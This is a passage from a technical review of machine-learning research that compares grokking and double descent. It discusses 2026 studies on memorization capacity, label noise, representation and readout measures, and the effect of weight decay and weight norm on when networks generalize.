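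Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest training set that gives good test accuracy, whereas Varma and colleagues define it as the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. This difference in definitions doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues also estimated their critical sizes from accuracy on held-out examples. The task and the large initial weights may matter too. If the critical size rises with model size, the argument from two crossing curves no longer explains why accuracy recovers in the largest networks.

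The role of memorization capacity has better support. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that language models could store about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter. When they trained models on text, double descent began once the dataset exceeded this capacity. They call the start of generalization at this point "grokking", but in the terms of Huang and colleagues it is closer to progression, because the model generalizes when it can no longer memorize everything.

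In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) added wrong labels to modular arithmetic data and found model-wise double descent across several training methods and network types. Stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to larger networks, as expected if weight decay reduces a network's capacity to memorize.

Networks solve modular addition with wave-like patterns in their weights. To see what their networks had learned, Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network could reach near-perfect test accuracy. The original network had learned the rule, but it had also memorized the wrong labels, which made its test answers less accurate.

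A network trained on correct labels can drop its memorizing circuit and still fit its training data. Most of the image experiments include wrong labels, which the network has to keep memorizing, so their second descent can't be a complete switch from a memorizing circuit to a generalizing one.

### Size changes the speeds themselves

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) is the recent work that comes closest to testing Claim 2, although that was not its aim. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table for ten primes from 97 to 139. For each network size, they measured how long the network took to generalize on division and how long it took to memorize an equivalent amount of random data.

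The smallest networks learned neither the training nor the test examples. Medium-sized ones generalized with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize the training set. Only the larger ones memorized first and generalized later. Both processes got faster as networks grew, but over this range memorization sped up more and eventually became the faster of the two. The size at which this happened had a correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking began across the ten primes, though grokking began at a size about 32% smaller.

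Their broad definition of grokking counts any delay that occurs in all ten runs. For division modulo 97, the shortest delays at some sizes were only two to five epochs. Still, the result fits the idea of competing learning speeds well and Claim 2 poorly, because enlarging a network can change whether it memorizes or generalizes first, which training it for longer cannot do.

The order of events as model size increases also differs from what Davies and colleagues found. In their experiment on division modulo 97, training accuracy became high at smaller sizes than test accuracy did. In Song and Ye's networks, both became high at about the same size. Song and Ye's use of dropout and stronger weight decay (1, compared with 0.00001 in the earlier study) may have made memorization harder. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) reports another sequence, in which networks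 with a bottleneck go from failing to memorize, to memorizing without grokking, to grokking with a shrinking delay. Model-wise grokking therefore seems to depend on the type of network and the training setup.

Even where enlarging a network makes it generalize sooner, the size of the speedup varies. Song and Ye's fitted formula implies that doubling the width of their transformers cuts the number of epochs needed to generalize by a factor of about four. Kataria trained networks without attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from different symbols, on similar tasks, and found that doubling the width cut the time by a factor of only about 1.2. Doubling the share of the table used for training cut it by a factor of about four. Kataria's formula implies that a network would have to be about 5,000 times wider to generalize ten times sooner, but the estimate is based on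 only three widths, so this figure only illustrates how weak the effect was.

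## Do later measurements and theories find one mechanism or two?

Davies and colleagues did not measure the learning speeds that their pattern model assumes. Several studies from 2026 track what changes inside networks during training, or derive both double descent and grokking from a more general theory. They mostly support the idea that something improves slowly before a network groks. The evidence on double descent is less clear, because wrong labels seem to cause much of the effect.

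### Measuring the representation and the readout separately

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network at its last layer. Everything before that layer turns an input into a list of numbers, the representation, which the readout turns into an answer. They rely mainly on three measures:

- Class separability is how easily a flat boundary can tell the classes apart. Chou and colleagues project the representation at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, and find roughly the smallest number at which the classes still separate at least half the time. A lower number means better separation.
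- Linear-probe accuracy is the accuracy of a new readout, trained from scratch on the frozen representation with strong weight decay. If the probe does better than the network, the network's own readout is making poor use of the representation.
- Kernel alignment is high when inputs with the same label have similar representations and inputs with different labels do not. Under idealized conditions, it determines how fast a new readout would start to learn.

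The experiments used small networks trained on three tasks that produce grokking: addition modulo 113, composing permutations of five objects, and sparse parity. In sparse parity, the input is 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three. In all three tasks, separability improved gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20–80% of the total improvement on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to jump.

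This is evidence against a strict version of the "lazy-to-rich" theory of Kumar and colleagues, in which the representation hardly changes until the network starts to generalize. It fits better with Claim 1, and with Amir's theorem that gradual learning can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. But the percentages include progress made before the network had fitted its training data. Where the percentages were lowest, almost all the improvement on test data came during the jump or later. And the parity transformer grokked in only one of three runs.

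Kernel alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples until the network generalized, when the gap closed. In control runs without grokking, the gap was much smaller. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout quickly fits the training data, while the representation slowly becomes good enough to support generalization.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Kernel alignment is computed from the representation and the labels, without the readout's weights, so the gap shows that the representation was better organized for training examples than for new ones. The control runs also differed in several ways at once. For one of the permutation networks, the control trained on 75% of the table instead of 42% and started with output weights a hundred times smaller. The extra training data alone could have narrowed the gap.

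### Double descent under the same measures

Chou and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% label noise, following Nakkiran and colleagues. While test accuracy fell, the classes became harder to separate in the network's representation, kernel alignment dropped, and probe accuracy stopped improving. As test accuracy recovered, the representation became more closely aligned with the wrong labels in the training set than with the correct ones. A linear probe was also more accurate than the network's own readout. Without label noise, neither the dip in test accuracy nor these other effects appeared.

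The representation improves steadily before grokking but deteriorates during the dip in test accuracy in double descent. Chou and colleagues describe both as a mismatch between representation and readout. This description is broad enough to cover both cases, but it doesn't explain why test accuracy should recover in the second descent if wrong labels increasingly dominate training.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. The largest network learned the correctly labeled images in the first 100 epochs. It then learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before starting to fall again.

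As training went on, correctly labeled and mislabeled images of the same class produced increasingly different activity in the later layers. Correctly classified test images produced activity similar to that of correctly labeled training images. The network had apparently confined much of its memorization to the mislabeled images. But this can't be the whole explanation for double descent, because the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well and didn't show it.

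### Artifacts and ordinary training

Some reported cases of grokking may not belong in the comparison. Chou and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit example from *Omnigrok*, using 1,000 training images and initial weights six times larger than usual. Before the network generalized, probe accuracy fell and the classes became harder to separate. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, neither this decline nor grokking occurred. They conclude that the delay in generalization was an artifact of a training recipe that damaged the representation early on.

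The disappearance of grokking under a different training recipe doesn't prove this by itself, since changing the recipe also removed grokking from the arithmetic tasks. The stronger evidence is that the digit network's representation got worse before it got better, while the arithmetic networks' representations improved from the start. By this standard, the digit example looks more like double descent with label noise than like grokking on arithmetic.

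*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a position paper by Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar, questions whether either phenomenon matters in ordinary training. They point out that training practices usually hide double descent, that grokking weakens on larger datasets, and that most examples of grokking outside arithmetic depend on inflated initial weights. They also report that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. That claim may now be too strong, as Kubo and colleagues cite reports of grokking in image classifiers and in the pretraining of large language models.

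Jeffares and van der Schaar still see value in studying such phenomena as tests of broad theories of learning, but they consider a separate explanation for each one less useful. A successful joint account of double descent and grokking would be closer to what they recommend, if it also predicted something about networks trained in the usual way.

### One framework, two places

Litman and Guo (2026) attempt such a broad theory in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. They treat all of a network's outputs on its training set as one long list of numbers. A "direction" is a way of changing these numbers together. Training reduces the loss along some directions, which they call the signal channel, and not at all along others, called the reservoir.

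They prove that error in the reservoir cannot affect any prediction on new data. Training changes new predictions only by changing the weights, and this error never contributes to a change in the weights. Test error therefore depends on where the real pattern (signal) and the label noise end up:

| | Signal channel: directions that training changes | Reservoir: directions that training leaves alone |
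|---|---|---|
| Signal | The network learns it and generalizes | The network misses it, which causes test error |
| Noise | The network fits it, which causes test error | Harmless to new predictions |

Litman and Guo list grokking and double descent separately. In grokking, signal moves from the reservoir into the signal channel as the network's features change. In double descent, noise moves between the two channels as model capacity grows past the interpolation threshold.

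This would mean two mechanisms within one theory, though the division between them is not entirely firm. Under the strict definition, a network that has fitted every wrong label has no label noise left in its reservoir. The theory can explain a second descent after that point only if some of the noise the network fits has little effect on new predictions.

An appendix allows for this in a simpler model, where the network's features stay fixed. There, using one more direction changes the expected test error by

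λ × (noise variance − signal²)

where λ measures how strongly the direction affects new predictions. Test error rises if the added direction contains more noise than signal and falls if it contains more signal. If λ is small, fitting noise there does little harm.

The same appendix gives an example of grokking with fixed features, so the grokking there does not depend on the features changing. The network first learns the fast directions, which mostly fit noise. It fits its training data by time 1,000, but test accuracy stays at chance until about time 100,000, when the slower signal directions begin to dominate. This resembles Claim 1 more than it resembles a move out of the reservoir.

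Litman and Guo also follow double descent as capacity grows but grokking as time passes, which accounts for some of the difference between the two phenomena. In their fixed-feature model, the signal error in each direction shrinks over time and the noise error grows. Heckel and Yilmaz's formula, which produces epoch-wise double descent, has the same two parts.

The theory also led to a change in the training method. In its simplest form, the optimizer updates a weight only if the training examples in a batch agree well enough on which way to move it. The condition is

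μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

where μ is the average gradient for that weight, σ² is its variance between examples and b is the number of examples in the batch. On division modulo 97, with a quarter of the table for training, a version of this method reached 95% test accuracy after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for the standard optimizer AdamW. On noisy measurements of a chaotic system, AdamW's test error fell and then rose as the network fitted the noise, while the new method kept it low. So one change both shortened grokking and reduced the fitting of noise. Litman and Guo did not try it on a double descent curve, which would be a natural next test.

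### Why weight decay has opposite effects

Weight decay is harder to reconcile with a shared explanation, because it can prevent the second descent but speeds up grokking. It may speed up grokking by hindering memorization, as Davies and colleagues suggested.

A formula from Litman and Guo shows why weight decay blocks slow features in a linear model. If the model would normally learn a feature at rate s, then with weight decay of strength λ (not the λ used above), the fraction it has learned by time t is

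s/(s + λ) × (1 − e^(−(s + λ)t))

For example, if λ = 0.01, a fast feature with s = 1 still reaches 99% of its full value, but a slow feature with s = 0.001 stops at about 9%, however long training lasts.

A linear model is slow to learn a feature that varies little between inputs, and it needs a large coefficient to use that feature, as in the two-feature example of Heckel and Yilmaz. In grokking, by contrast, Varma and colleagues found that the slowly learned rule needs smaller weights than memorization does once there is enough data.

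The two results are therefore compatible, since in both cases weight decay works against the solution that needs larger weights. But slow patterns need larger weights than fast ones in the linear theory of double descent, and smaller weights in grokking. Under Claim 1 they are the same kind of pattern, and a theory based only on learning speed could not distinguish them.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, separated the size of the weights from the strength of weight decay. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition and first recorded the weight norm at which an unrestricted network generalized, its "natural" norm. In new runs, they waited until the network had memorized its training data, then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of this value. Weight decay stayed the same. For addition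 modulo 59, with 16 networks per setting, the median number of steps before generalization was:

| Weight norm, relative to the natural norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The time to generalize grows exponentially with the weight norm up to about 1.25 times the natural norm, roughly doubling with each increase of 0.1 in the relative norm. Beyond 1.25, it grows more slowly. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

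The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so grokking doesn't require the norm to reach a particular value. A smaller norm also helped after memorization was complete. So if Davies and colleagues are right that weight decay hinders memorization, it must do more than make the data harder to memorize initially. It may also help break down what the network has already memorized, as Varma and colleagues proposed.

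The result has limits. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals, holding the norm of one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect. On sparse parity, weaker weight decay could do everything that holding the norm high did.

### A different kind of transition?

Truong and colleagues call epoch-wise double descent "mechanistically distinct" from grokking. Their reason is that in a multi-task linear model, double descent is a saddle-node bifurcation. This is a point at which two resting states of a system, one stable and one unstable, meet and disappear as some setting changes. The standard example is

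dx/dt = r + x²

If r is negative, x has a stable resting point at −√(−r) and an unstable one at +√(−r). These points merge when r reaches zero and disappear when r is positive. When r is slightly above zero, x still moves slowly through the region where they used to be. The passage takes a time of about π/√r, so making r a hundred times smaller makes it ten times longer. Truong and colleagues give the same square-root law for double descent and contrast it with the much steeper exponential growth they measured for grokking.

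The paper's review of related work says that this puts the two phenomena in different universality classes (groups of systems that follow the same scaling laws near a transition). Its discussion section says only that the mechanisms differ, and declines to make the stronger claim because the range of sizes tested was limited.

Even the weaker claim has little support. The paper does not derive the bifurcation. In Heckel and Yilmaz's linear regression, double descent occurs while each coefficient moves smoothly towards a single final value, so double descent can occur without a resting state disappearing.

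The comparison also draws on different models, and the scaling law can depend on which setting one varies. In Amir's linear model, for instance, the grokking delay grows in proportion to 1/κ₂, which is neither a square-root nor an exponential law. A fair comparison would vary the same setting in one network that shows both double descent and grokking.

### Arithmetic with wrong labels

Liu and Lu come closer to this by adding label noise, which is usual in double descent experiments, to modular addition, the usual task for studying grokking. They trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units on half of the addition table modulo 113, for 200,000 epochs each. They gave up to 80% of the training examples a random wrong answer but tested the networks only on examples with correct answers.

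The networks showed double descent across sizes, and they still contained the rule at 80% noise, when the training set had only about 1,300 correct equations and 5,100 wrong ones. Liu and Lu recovered the rule by filtering out frequencies that could still fit many of the wrong labels but helped little with new sums.

This resembles what Chou and colleagues found in ResNet18, where a probe gave more correct answers than the network did. In both cases, the network had learned more about the correct answers than its output showed. A network's ability to fit noise also affects the shape of the curve. When Liu and Lu made a network treat a + b and b + a identically, it could not memorize different random answers for the two, so it never reached the interpolation threshold. Test accuracy no longer rose steadily in the largest networks.

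Early in training, the networks unexpectedly fitted wrong labels sooner than correct ones, whereas Kubo and colleagues saw the opposite on photographs. This is possibly because a network can use visual similarities between photographs before it has learned much, while the correct answers in an addition table look as arbitrary as the wrong ones until it finds the rule. The training method may also matter. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every step and also found that networks fitted wrong labels sooner early in training on handwritten digits, while Kubo and colleagues used batches of 512 images.

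For Claim 1, this means that label noise alone does not produce the early useful heuristic that separates epoch-wise double descent from grokking. The arithmetic networks seem to memorize first, as in grokking, and then to keep memorizing because of the wrong labels. Liu and Lu report double descent across model sizes, so it remains open whether a single network of this kind would also show it during training.
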